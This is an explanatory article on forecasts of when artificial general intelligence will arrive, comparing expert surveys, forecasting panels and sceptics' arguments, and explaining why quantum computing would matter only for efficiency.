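# When artificial general intelligence might arrive: the forty-to-fifty-year estimate, its rivals, and whether quantum computing is needed

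## What the forecasts predict, and what a quantum computer is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or beats people at nearly all cognitive tasks. People have argued for years about when it will arrive and whether it can run on ordinary computer chips or will need a quantum computer, which calculates with the quantum states of very small physical systems.

In late 2026, forecasts of when AGI would arrive ranged from the present to the end of the century. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers that October, and 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed, while 3.9% thought it impossible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expected it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Portfolio's *Nem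 csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the newest large survey of AI researchers, which the research project AI Impacts took in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Respondents gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2042 under one wording of the question and by 2098 under another. The old standard estimate of forty to fifty years would now mean 2066 to 2076. Today's AI runs on ordinary chips. People who think AGI will need quantum computers argue either that minds depend on quantum effects or that ordinary chips will prove too weak.

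### Five things people forecast under one name

These dates are forecasts of more than one event. AI Impacts asks about two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines the first, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. The second event, full automation of labour, arrives when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, the two events should fall close together, but respondents put them decades apart.

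Under an older and much less demanding definition of HLMI, machines need only carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. This definition comes from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses it.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a standing panel of AI specialists and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-range world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's definition of AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that professional performs.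 The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It is compared with professionals' performance in 2025, so the threshold does not rise if professionals improve.

The forecasting site Metaculus sets four tests, which a single system must pass. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, has them in full:

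- The system gets through a two-hour conversation, with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to unmask it.
- Given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 or something equivalent.
- It averages 90% on a broad question-and-answer test of expert knowledge, with no subject below 75%.
- It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems, counting only one answer to each.

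80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, finds this list both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so a system might do most remote jobs and still fail the car test. But none of the four tests requires long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system might pass them all and be unable to do most remote jobs.

The most demanding purely cognitive target is AI that dominates top human experts (TED-AI). Such a system matches or exceeds the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Sarma and colleagues trace the term TED-AI to the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt.

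Here are the five, with the most recent group median (the year by which the group gives a 50% chance) where the polls and sites above provide one.

| Target | Standard | Physical work | Cost limit | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Better than human workers at every task | Included | Below human cost | 2042 |
| Full automation of labour | Better than human workers in every occupation | Included | Below human cost | 2098 |
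| LEAP's AGI | Better than the 90th-percentile professional on 90% of tasks | Excluded | Five times human cost | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Metaculus's general AI | Four set tests | One model car | None | November 2030 |
| TED-AI | Equal to the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Excluded | None | – |

Some dates in circulation belong to none of these. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose AI for coding. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate was the middle of 2028. An Automated Coder is a milestone on the way to AGI, so a reader who mistakes it for AGI will think Kokotajlo expects AGI sooner than he does. The Cybernews poll also used an easier standard. It asked about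 a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is considerably easier than handling every task that well.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: the first system with the capability, its use in widespread products, and measurable effects on the economy or national security. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. Software spreads faster than electric motors did, so that delay is not a direct estimate for AGI.

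### How to read a date

A forecast of this kind is a curve that climbs from near zero, and its height at any year is the chance that the event has happened by then. The median is the year the curve reaches 50%, and the 10% date is the year it reaches 10%. The 10% date matters more to anyone who has to prepare for an early arrival. In the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, the median for HLMI was 2047, twenty-four years off, and the 10% date was 2027.

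Grace and colleagues asked each respondent in that survey for three points on a probability curve, either the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%, or the chance at three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. They fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both steps require judgement calls. Averaging also mixes each person's own uncertainty with the disagreement between people. If half of a panel were certain of 2030 and the other half certain of 2090, the average would stay at 50% for the sixty years in between, and any year picked from that gap as the median would match nobody's forecast.

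LEAP's figures make a good exercise, because the headline date carries a condition. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. *If* that happens, the experts put a 25% chance on its happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. To drop the "if", multiply by 0.8, which gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. On that reckoning even odds come around 2057, some seven years after the date that a newspaper would quote. (This is rough, since the 80% and the years are medians of separate answers.)

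These curves usually have a long right tail, meaning they stretch further on the late side, because there is a limit to how early AGI can come but not to how late. On Metaculus in 2026, the median for general AI was November 2030, with a quarter of the probability before late March 2028 and another quarter after October 2036. Those dates are less than three years before the median and almost six years after it. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Hadshar describes, the superforecasters' median for a similar four-test system was 2060, and their 90% range ran from 2035 to 2120, or from 25 years before the median to 60 years after it.

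A forecast that AGI is "forty years away" summarizes a curve of probabilities over time, not a schedule of remaining work with a finishing date. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year that it has not arrived yet. For the median to be forty years away, that chance must be about 1.7% a year. The 10% date is then only six years away, around the start of 2033, and the 90% date is 133 years away, in 2159. If ten years pass without AGI, this forecaster can consistently still say "forty years". Real forecasters do not believe in a constant chance, and their curves have other shapes, but the example shows how little the median alone determines about the rest of the curve.

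### Qubits, amplitudes and measurement

An ordinary, or classical, computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits. Each qubit has two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Amplitudes are complex numbers, so they can be negative or have an imaginary part. Measuring a qubit gives either 0 or 1, and the probability of each result is the square of its amplitude's distance from zero. Measurement also erases the original amplitudes, leaving the qubit in the state that matches the result.

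A qubit differs from a tossed coin because amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can cancel. A standard operation called a Hadamard gate turns a qubit that is certainly 0 into one with equal amplitudes of about 0.71 for 0 and for 1. Measuring it now would give either result half the time, because 0.71 squared is about a half. The gate turns a 1 into 0.71 for 0 and minus 0.71 for 1, so if it is applied again before any measurement, the qubit can reach 1 by two routes, which contribute +½ and −½ and add up to zero. The two contributions to 0 are both +½ and add up to 1, so the qubit is certain to be 0 again. A second coin toss, by contrast, is as random as the first. Physicists call the cancelling and reinforcing of amplitudes interference, and quantum algorithms get their speed by exploiting it.

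A useful quantum algorithm has to arrange the interference so that the contributions to each wrong answer cancel and those to the right one add up, without knowing the right answer beforehand. Popular accounts often skip this step and say that a quantum computer is fast because it tries all answers at once. In Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls that the fundamental misstep, from which the other errors follow. A set of qubits can hold an amplitude for every possible answer, but measuring them when those amplitudes are equal gives one answer at random, which anyone could pick without the machine. In 1994, Peter Shor found a way to arrange the interference for splitting a number into its prime factors, a problem whose difficulty protects much of online commerce. Researchers have since found such arrangements for other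 problems, always by exploiting some special mathematical structure in the problem. For many important problems, most experts expect a quantum computer to help modestly or not at all.

Stray fields and warm objects nearby can also ruin a calculation by, in effect, measuring the qubits too early. This failure is called decoherence, and the known remedy is error correction, which uses many unreliable physical qubits to make one reliable "logical" qubit.

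### What a machine can compute, and what it can compute in time

There are problems that no classical computer can solve, however long it runs. The standard example is deciding, for any program, whether it will eventually stop. Quantum computers cannot solve these problems either. As Dorit Aharonov explains in the survey *Quantum Computation*, a classical machine can write down all the amplitudes of a quantum computer and update them step by step. This may take enormously long, but it gives the same result, so the two kinds of machine differ only in efficiency. Someone arguing that AGI needs quantum computing can therefore claim either that intelligence needs some calculation that would take too long on ordinary chips, or that minds do something beyond computation altogether. In the second case, an ordinary quantum computer would not be enough.

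Efficiency here means how the number of steps a method needs grows with the size of the problem. On a machine that does a billion steps a second, a method that needs *n*² steps for an input of *n* bits takes 2.5 microseconds at *n* = 50 and ten microseconds at *n* = 100. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps takes thirteen days at *n* = 50 and about forty trillion years at *n* = 100. Computer scientists call a problem efficiently computable when some method solves it in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of *n*. A quantum speedup in the strong sense moves a problem from growth like 2ⁿ to growth like a fixed power of *n*. For small inputs, the quantum machine may well be slower than an ordinary one.

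The amplitudes themselves grow in the second way. One qubit has two, two qubits have four (for 00, 01, 10 and 11), and each further qubit doubles the number. A classical computer normally uses 16 bytes for each amplitude. By that measure a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can manage about 30 qubits, as *A Herculean task* (2023) works out. For 50 qubits the sum is:

2⁵⁰ amplitudes × 16 bytes ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁶ bytes, or about 18 petabytes.

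That is more than a million such laptops. De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer*, reached this memory limit on JUPITER, a machine at Jülich in Germany. The usable memory across 16,384 processors was one-eighth of what they needed. They fit all 50 qubits by compressing each amplitude from 16 bytes to 2, with some loss of precision, and completed the first full simulation of that size. A 51st qubit would have doubled the memory required.

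Ordinary machines can do some quantum calculations. De Raedt and colleagues describe shortcuts that handle 64 qubits on modest equipment if the calculation creates few links between the qubits. Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani showed long ago that a classical machine can also do without the huge memory, but their method still takes exponential time. Nobody knows a fast classical method for the general case, and most specialists expect that none exists. If they are right, quantum computers will break the long-standing assumption in computer science that an ordinary machine with access to random numbers can efficiently imitate any reasonable computer. *Sampling and the complexity of nature* (2020) describes quantum computers as the first model of computation that would break this assumption.

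Nobody has proved that quantum computers can efficiently solve problems that classical computers can't. Theorists write P for the problems that a classical computer solves efficiently, BQP for those that a quantum computer solves efficiently, and PSPACE for those that a classical computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and any amount of time. P lies inside BQP, and BQP lies inside PSPACE. Proving that BQP is larger than P would therefore also prove that PSPACE is larger than P, which is a famously hard problem, and *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) ranks the question with the hardest in the field. The evidence so far is that people have looked for fast classical methods and failed to find them, though Aaronson notes in Quanta Magazine that several supposed quantum speedups disappeared when somebody found a classical algorithm that did about as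 well.

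## Where the forty-to-fifty-year estimate came from, and what became of it

From about 2016 to 2022, experts usually put AGI forty to fifty years away. In AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, the researchers who replied gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061, 45 years away. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports that machine learning researchers newly contacted in 2019 gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, 41 years away. Metaculus is open to anyone and uses its own definition. Its forecasters' median in 2020 was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. AI Impacts' repeat survey in the summer of 2022 and the superforecasters in that year's forecasting tournament both gave 2060.

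Grace and colleagues list nine surveys of AI experts between 2009 and 2019, including Müller and Bostrom's poll of 2012 and 2013. Respondents to that poll put the date for even odds of HLMI somewhere between 2040 and 2050, about 27 to 38 years ahead. The date in the 2016 survey was later, but this need not mean that anyone had changed their mind, because the two polls went to different people and Müller and Bostrom used a much less demanding definition of HLMI than AI Impacts does.

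Someone who says "forty to fifty years" in December 2026 is predicting a later date than most of these groups did. The 2016 respondents' date of 2061 is now 35 years away. Only the 2020 Metaculus forecasters' median, around 2070, is still more than forty years away.

### How AI Impacts surveys researchers

AI Impacts writes to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. In 2016 and 2022 it used the two major machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and from 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. As AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains, the team tries to reach every author whose contact details it can find, about 20,000 people in 2023, rather than choosing experts itself. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI risk would not be especially keen or reluctant to open it. The team also sends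 reminders, pays respondents, and tests draft questions by having people think aloud as they answer.

The 2023 survey got replies from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those invited. Surveys with very long invitation lists usually get low response rates. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for a list of more than 20,000 people was around 10%. Another large survey of AI researchers, published in 2025, had a 4% response rate. About 95% of those who answered at least one question in the 2023 survey reached the end. The software randomly gave respondents different sets of questions, and 1,714 of them estimated when HLMI would arrive.

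The team fits a gamma curve to each person's three points, adjusting one number for the curve's shape and another for how far it stretches out in time. If a researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 53, a gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years passes almost exactly through all three points. Most answers will fit less closely, because a curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three arbitrary points.

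The method also assumes that HLMI will eventually arrive, because every gamma curve climbs towards 100%. If a researcher thinks there is a one-in-three chance that HLMI will never come, no gamma curve can represent that view, and the fitting turns the doubt into a chance of very late arrival.

The last step is to average the curves rather than the dates, because a few extreme dates would dominate the average. 80,000 Hours notes that some respondents in 2023 gave dates hundreds of years away. For example, if three researchers each think the yearly chance is constant, and their medians are 10, 20 and 1,000 years, the average of those medians is 343 years. After 28 years, their curves reach about 86%, 62% and 2%, which average 50%. The combined median is therefore 28 years, much closer to what two of the three researchers think.

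### From 2061 to 2042

AI Impacts has kept its questions almost the same since 2016, so the four rounds make an unusually good series.

| Round | Sources of invited authors | Median date for HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two conferences | 2061 | 45 |
| Summer 2022 | Two conferences | 2060 | 38 |
| October 2023 | Five conferences and a journal | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | Five conferences and a journal | 2042 | 18 |

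The wait shrank by 27 years over eight calendar years. Eight of those 27 years came from time passing, and the other 19 came from the predicted date moving earlier. Thirteen of those 19 came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. In the six years before that, the date barely moved, so the wait shortened by about a year each year. The wait has never stayed constant in this series, contrary to the common complaint that AGI is always the same number of years away.

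The big drop followed a year in which OpenAI launched ChatGPT, thousands of people signed public letters about AI safety, and governments began to discuss regulation. The survey had also added four sources of names and had nearly four times as many respondents, but this probably did not cause the drop. Grace and colleagues compared respondents from the two original conferences with those from the four new sources and found similar opinions. They also tested the shift among respondents who had named years for fixed probabilities, and found that chance would very rarely produce so large a difference (*p* = 0.0001). The 2023 invitation linked to past survey material, but if that influenced anyone, it ought to have pulled the answers towards the old date of 2060.

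Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys had 32 tasks in common, including folding laundry and writing simple Python code. Respondents moved 21 of these earlier and 11 later, with an average shift of one year. Of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, later respondents moved 15 to later dates and only three to earlier ones, even though the forecast for HLMI moved 14 years earlier between 2016 and 2023.

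The difference arises partly because most of the task dates had little room to move by 13 years. In 2023 respondents gave all but six of 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. But it also suggests that respondents did not work out their dates for HLMI by adding up the steps leading to it. Those dates look more like a general impression of how fast the field is moving, which ChatGPT could change very quickly.

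One check on the 2023 date relies less on general impressions. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it, and projected that rate forward. If ten years of work had covered a third of the distance, for example, another twenty would complete it. The median projection was 19 years, not far from the 24 years that respondents gave when asked directly. The projection assumes a steady pace, but 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, while 17% said it had been faster in the first half, so a projection that allowed for acceleration would have given an earlier date. It would still apply only to single areas of AI, though, and a machine that does everything could not arrive until the slowest area had reached human level.

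According to Portfolio, the team sent invitations for the fourth round to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies (10%). It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. Their median date was 2042, five years earlier than in the previous round, which took place fourteen months before.

These answers were already 21 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026, and AI had improved faster in that time than most people expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. He concluded that AI experts had underestimated the pace, though by less than superforecasters or the public. If the same researchers answered again today, they would quite possibly give a date before 2042.

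### Who is missing from the samples

The AI Impacts surveys probably under-represent researchers at the companies that build the most advanced AI. AI Impacts finds its respondents through their publications, and Portfolio reports that these companies have been publishing less and less at the relevant conferences. Their staff work with models that nobody outside the companies has seen. Including more of them would probably make the median earlier, if their views are similar to their employers'. In January 2025 the heads of the leading companies were predicting AGI within two to five years, according to 80,000 Hours, which also points out that they have money to raise and products to sell. The AI Impacts surveys cannot show how far their research staff agree with them.

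Geography also biases the result toward later dates. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to reply in 2023, and they expected HLMI sooner than other respondents. Grace and colleagues found this gap in forecasts between Asian and North American graduates in all three rounds from 2016 to 2023.

Other gaps may make the surveyed date too early. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys like these may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. AI Impacts accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably more willing than others to take part, but argues that there are too few of them to matter much. Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them, and that figure must include many people outside the safety field. Some invitees also refuse because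 of the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined the 2023 survey after reading them, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A very small informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that about a tenth of non-respondents refused for this reason, although the team thinks the real share is lower.

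None of these groups seems large enough to cancel out the 19-year shift. The sample's make-up also changed little between rounds, so a steady bias would affect the dates themselves more than the change in them. One exception is that the leading companies have grown more secretive. But if that has kept people who expect early dates out of the later rounds, the real fall was steeper than the published one.

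The sample is also limited to AI researchers. HLMI, as AI Impacts defines it, must cost less than human workers and do physical jobs. When that happens depends partly on the price of robots and electricity, and someone who publishes on learning algorithms may know no more about those than any other educated person.

### Metaculus forecasters moved furthest

Forecasts on Metaculus changed more than any of the surveys did. In 2020, the median forecast for its four-test system was about 50 years away, and by early 2025 it was around 2031. Over the next year it moved two years later, and 80,000 Hours reports a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033 as of February 2026. The latest median is November 2030, less than four years away.

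Some of that fall may reflect a change in who was forecasting. Metaculus lets anyone forecast instead of drawing a sample, and this question has nearly 2,000 forecasts. 80,000 Hours suspects that they come from people who are unusually interested in AI, and the boom after ChatGPT could easily have drawn in more of them. AI Impacts can at least compare the groups it invited in different years. On Metaculus, there is no good way to tell how much of the change came from people revising their forecasts and how much from new people forecasting earlier dates. The surveys moved in the same direction, but the size of the fall on Metaculus is hard to trust.

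### What an expert panel expected in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids some of these problems because its organisers choose the members and question the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes experts drawn from computer science, economics and technology, including technical staff at frontier AI companies, whom the AI Impacts surveys tend to miss. The panel's eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, both on the condition that most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. Both groups put the chance of such agreement at 80%.

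The panel's median date for AGI is eight years later than the AI Impacts median for HLMI. The panel's AGI should arrive first, because it does not have to do physical work and may cost up to five times as much as a human worker. The panellists also answered more than a year after the AI Impacts respondents and had seen more progress. But the two groups contain different people and answered differently worded questions, and wording alone can move such dates by decades.

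The panel's wording probably makes its dates later, because the question is when most panellists will *agree* that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks colleagues will argue about it for five years should answer 2050. After outside criticism, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected an earlier report that had missed this distinction and presented a forecast of what panellists would say as if it were a plain probability, according to a note on its *Introducing LEAP*.

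The panel has forecast the date of AGI only once, so there is no trend to follow, but it has twice rated how important a technology AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts who replied both times raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. Despite nine months of fast progress, about three-quarters of these experts and superforecasters stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level. They gave their second answers before autumn 2026, when, by Todd's account, AI solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics.

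Forty years from December 2026 is 2066, just past the experts' upper quartile of 2065. The typical expert therefore thinks that AGI will probably come sooner than the old estimate implies, but still gives a one-in-four chance of a wait about that long or longer, assuming that the panel agrees on AGI at some point this century. (This is how a typical expert divides up the probability. It does not mean that a quarter of the experts believe in the late date.)

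Without that assumption, the chance of a long wait is considerably higher. The typical expert's answers imply a roughly 40% chance that the panel will still not have agreed on AGI by 2065. Half of that is for 2066 to 2099, and the other half is for 2100 or later, or never. "Forty to fifty years" from today means 2066 to 2076, which gets only part of the roughly 20% for 2066 to 2099.

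## The case that it is still forty years away or more

A very long wait is hardly a fringe idea among the LEAP experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that, across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation in forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Some panellists therefore probably expect AGI much later than the panel's median of 2050.

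The best-known sceptics of 2025 and 2026 mostly reject early dates for AGI without offering a late one. For example, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, rules out AGI in 2026 or 2027.

Rodney Brooks comes closer to the old estimate. He has worked in AI and robotics for fifty years, and a company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. In 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he reviewed in summer 2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He still expects no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and none that understands people as a six-year-old does before 2050. Since these are his earliest dates, his view implies that a machine that can do everything people do could easily be forty years away.

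### Discoveries that nobody can schedule

People who expect a long wait usually argue that today's AI lacks abilities that more computing power will not supply. Three come up again and again:

- **Continual learning** means getting better through use. A new employee improves over the first year, but developers normally finish training a language model before they release it. The model can consult notes from earlier conversations without changing anything in its network.
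- **Data efficiency** means learning from few examples. The game-playing system AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours of training. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would get through fewer than 200,000.
- **Reliable generalisation** means coping with situations unlike those in training. When much of San Francisco lost power in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. But they often asked a remote human to confirm what to do, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions, as Brooks (2026) recounts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*.

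The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had 24 experienced researchers review the field between summer 2024 and spring 2025. They found that AI planned badly over long periods, could not learn continuously and had no structured memory of past events, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The AAAI also surveyed 475 people, 76% of whom thought it unlikely or very unlikely that adding computing power and data to current models would lead to AGI, according to TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*.

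That 76%, probably the sceptics' most quoted number, comes from a question about a single route to AGI, not about when AGI will arrive. A respondent could reject that route and still expect somebody to find a better one next year. The answers are also getting old. IBM's *Beyond big models* quotes Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI review, as saying at the time that AI "still struggles with fundamental reasoning tasks". That claim is much harder to defend now that AI has solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

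Playtech reports that in the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 52.4% of the 103 researchers thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be. Yet 66% said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. That is 54 people who thought a breakthrough was needed and 68 who gave an early date, so at least 19 must have said both.

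Demis Hassabis also listed much the same gaps as the AAAI researchers in January 2026, including continual learning, learning from a few examples, long-term memory and planning, according to Fortune (2026). He thought that "one or two more breakthroughs" might be enough, and he expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. So plenty of people agree with the long-range sceptics that something is missing, but expect someone to find it sooner.

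Brooks answers that discoveries are slow. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, published in August 2026, he estimated that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and that some ideas take far longer. His main example is neural networks. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of a neuron in 1943, and by 1960 researchers had settled on the simple version that networks still use. Networks with many layers took over image recognition only in 2012, and today's language models followed about a decade later. Brooks counts that as sixty years of research. Once a method works in the laboratory, a "gold rush" often follows, with a major improvement to the same idea every six months or so. He thinks people often predict badly because they confuse the very different speeds of research, hype, deployment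 and economic change.

He also expects no clear successor to today's artificial neurons by 2036, although the cost of training gives companies a huge incentive to find one.

The same history also supports a shorter estimate. Brooks notes in his January scorecard that the key paper behind language models appeared in June 2017 and that people generally accepted them as the next big thing in AI in 2023, six years later. The right figure is six years if the missing discoveries resemble a new way of arranging a neural network, and sixty if they resemble the neural network itself, but nobody knows which. When a reader suggested that technology cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people had made this mistake in all his examples and that there was "no reason to assume that this time is different". But none of the earlier technologies could do research. If AI can now take over some of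 the work of improving AI, that is at least one reason to expect a shorter cycle.

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI needs three more discoveries and that each takes 15 years on average, the middle of Brooks's usual range. Suppose also that the chance of making each discovery is the same every year, no matter how long researchers have been looking. If they must finish one discovery before starting on the next, the average wait for all three is 3 × 15 = 45 years.

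If they can work on all three at once, the first arrives after 5 years on average, because there are three chances of success each year instead of one. The second takes another 7.5 years and the last another 15, for a total of 27.5 years. If research runs three times faster, each wait shrinks to a third of its length.

| Pace of research | One after another | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| As in the past | 45 years (2071) | 27.5 years (2054) |
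| Three times faster | 15 years (2041) | 9 years (2036) |

Only the top left cell gives the traditional forty to fifty years. Defending that range with these numbers requires arguing both that the discoveries depend on one another and that AI will not speed up research much. It is possible that the discoveries depend on one another. For instance, continual learning might be useless until systems generalise well enough to draw the right lessons from experience. The claim that AI will not speed up research much looks harder to defend than it did a few years ago.

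Hassabis thinks AGI needs fewer discoveries than Brooks does, but he must also expect them to come far faster. If each breakthrough took 15 years, even one would put AGI around 2041, later than Hassabis's date.

### Ten steps that must all succeed

AGI could also be a long way off because many separate things have to go right first. The most detailed version of this argument is Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry in an essay contest run by the funding organisation Open Philanthropy. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI, so neither was hostile to AI.

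They set a high bar for what they call transformative AGI. By 2043, AI must be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and companies must have deployed it at scale. They then estimate the chance of each of ten steps, assuming the previous ones have succeeded.

| Step | Chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for AGI | 60% | 60% |
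| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Industry builds enough chips and power plants | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not delay it past the deadline | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself does not cause such a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.4% |
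| Economic depression does not | 95% | 0.4% |

The result is 0.4%. The running cost lowers it the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders base that step on how much computation a human brain performs and how much cheaper chips are likely to get. Without the five kinds of delay, the result would still be only 1.1%.

Multiplying ten guessed probabilities almost always gives a low result. Ten steps that are each 90% likely have a 35% chance of all happening, and at 80% each the chance falls to 11%. For even odds, the steps would need to average about 93%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any framework like theirs is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they believe all their steps are necessary.

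Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected to this in the online discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. He called the story "unreasonably conjunctive", meaning it requires too many things to go right together. He compared it to estimating how often the sum of five random numbers is above average. This happens half the time, but someone who thought all five numbers had to be above average would say one time in 32.

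Sanders replied that the estimates already allow for links between the steps, because each one assumes that the earlier steps succeed. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* agrees that AI progress, running costs and the necessary scale of manufacturing are "massively correlated", and says that its 46% estimate for chip production would be far lower if it did not assume success in the earlier steps.

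This is a good answer to the charge that they ignored correlation, but it doesn't address the more serious part of Christiano's objection. Conditional probabilities, if they are right, give the chance that all ten things happen, but they don't show that all ten have to happen. A very capable AI could do useful work with mediocre robots, and very efficient software would need fewer chips. Success in one area can make up for failure in another, as a high number can make up for a low one in Christiano's sum.

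Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do allow for some of this. Their 46% for chips and power is an average over seven possible levels of need. These range from fewer than 100,000 silicon wafers, which industry would almost certainly make, to more than a billion, which it almost certainly could not make. Their war estimate also allows for a severe war that doesn't delay AGI past the deadline. They put the chance of a severe war at 40% and the chance that it would cause such a delay at 75%, which gives a 30% chance of failure at that step.

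Christiano thought the running-cost estimate was the weakest part of the paper. He argued that if the brain performs as much computation as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suppose, matching human vision should take millions of times more computing power than anyone had ever used, yet machines already matched people on a range of measurable visual tasks. Sanders denied assuming that AI has to imitate neurons precisely. Christiano still could not see where else the estimate came from, and his example suggests that 16% was too low.

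By the end of the exchange, they agreed that they differed most on how fast AI would improve itself. If it improves itself quickly, many of the ten steps get easier at the same time.

The first step now looks much more likely than 60%, because AI has progressed so much faster since 2023 than most forecasters expected. The second has been only partly tested. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that AI learns fast when a computer can run the task and score the result, as in chess, and slowly when every attempt takes place in the real world. Many of the biggest recent successes have been in mathematics and programming, where computers can often check the work. Sanders gave swimming instruction as an example of the difficult kind, because he could not imagine a system learning it through millions of trials on children.

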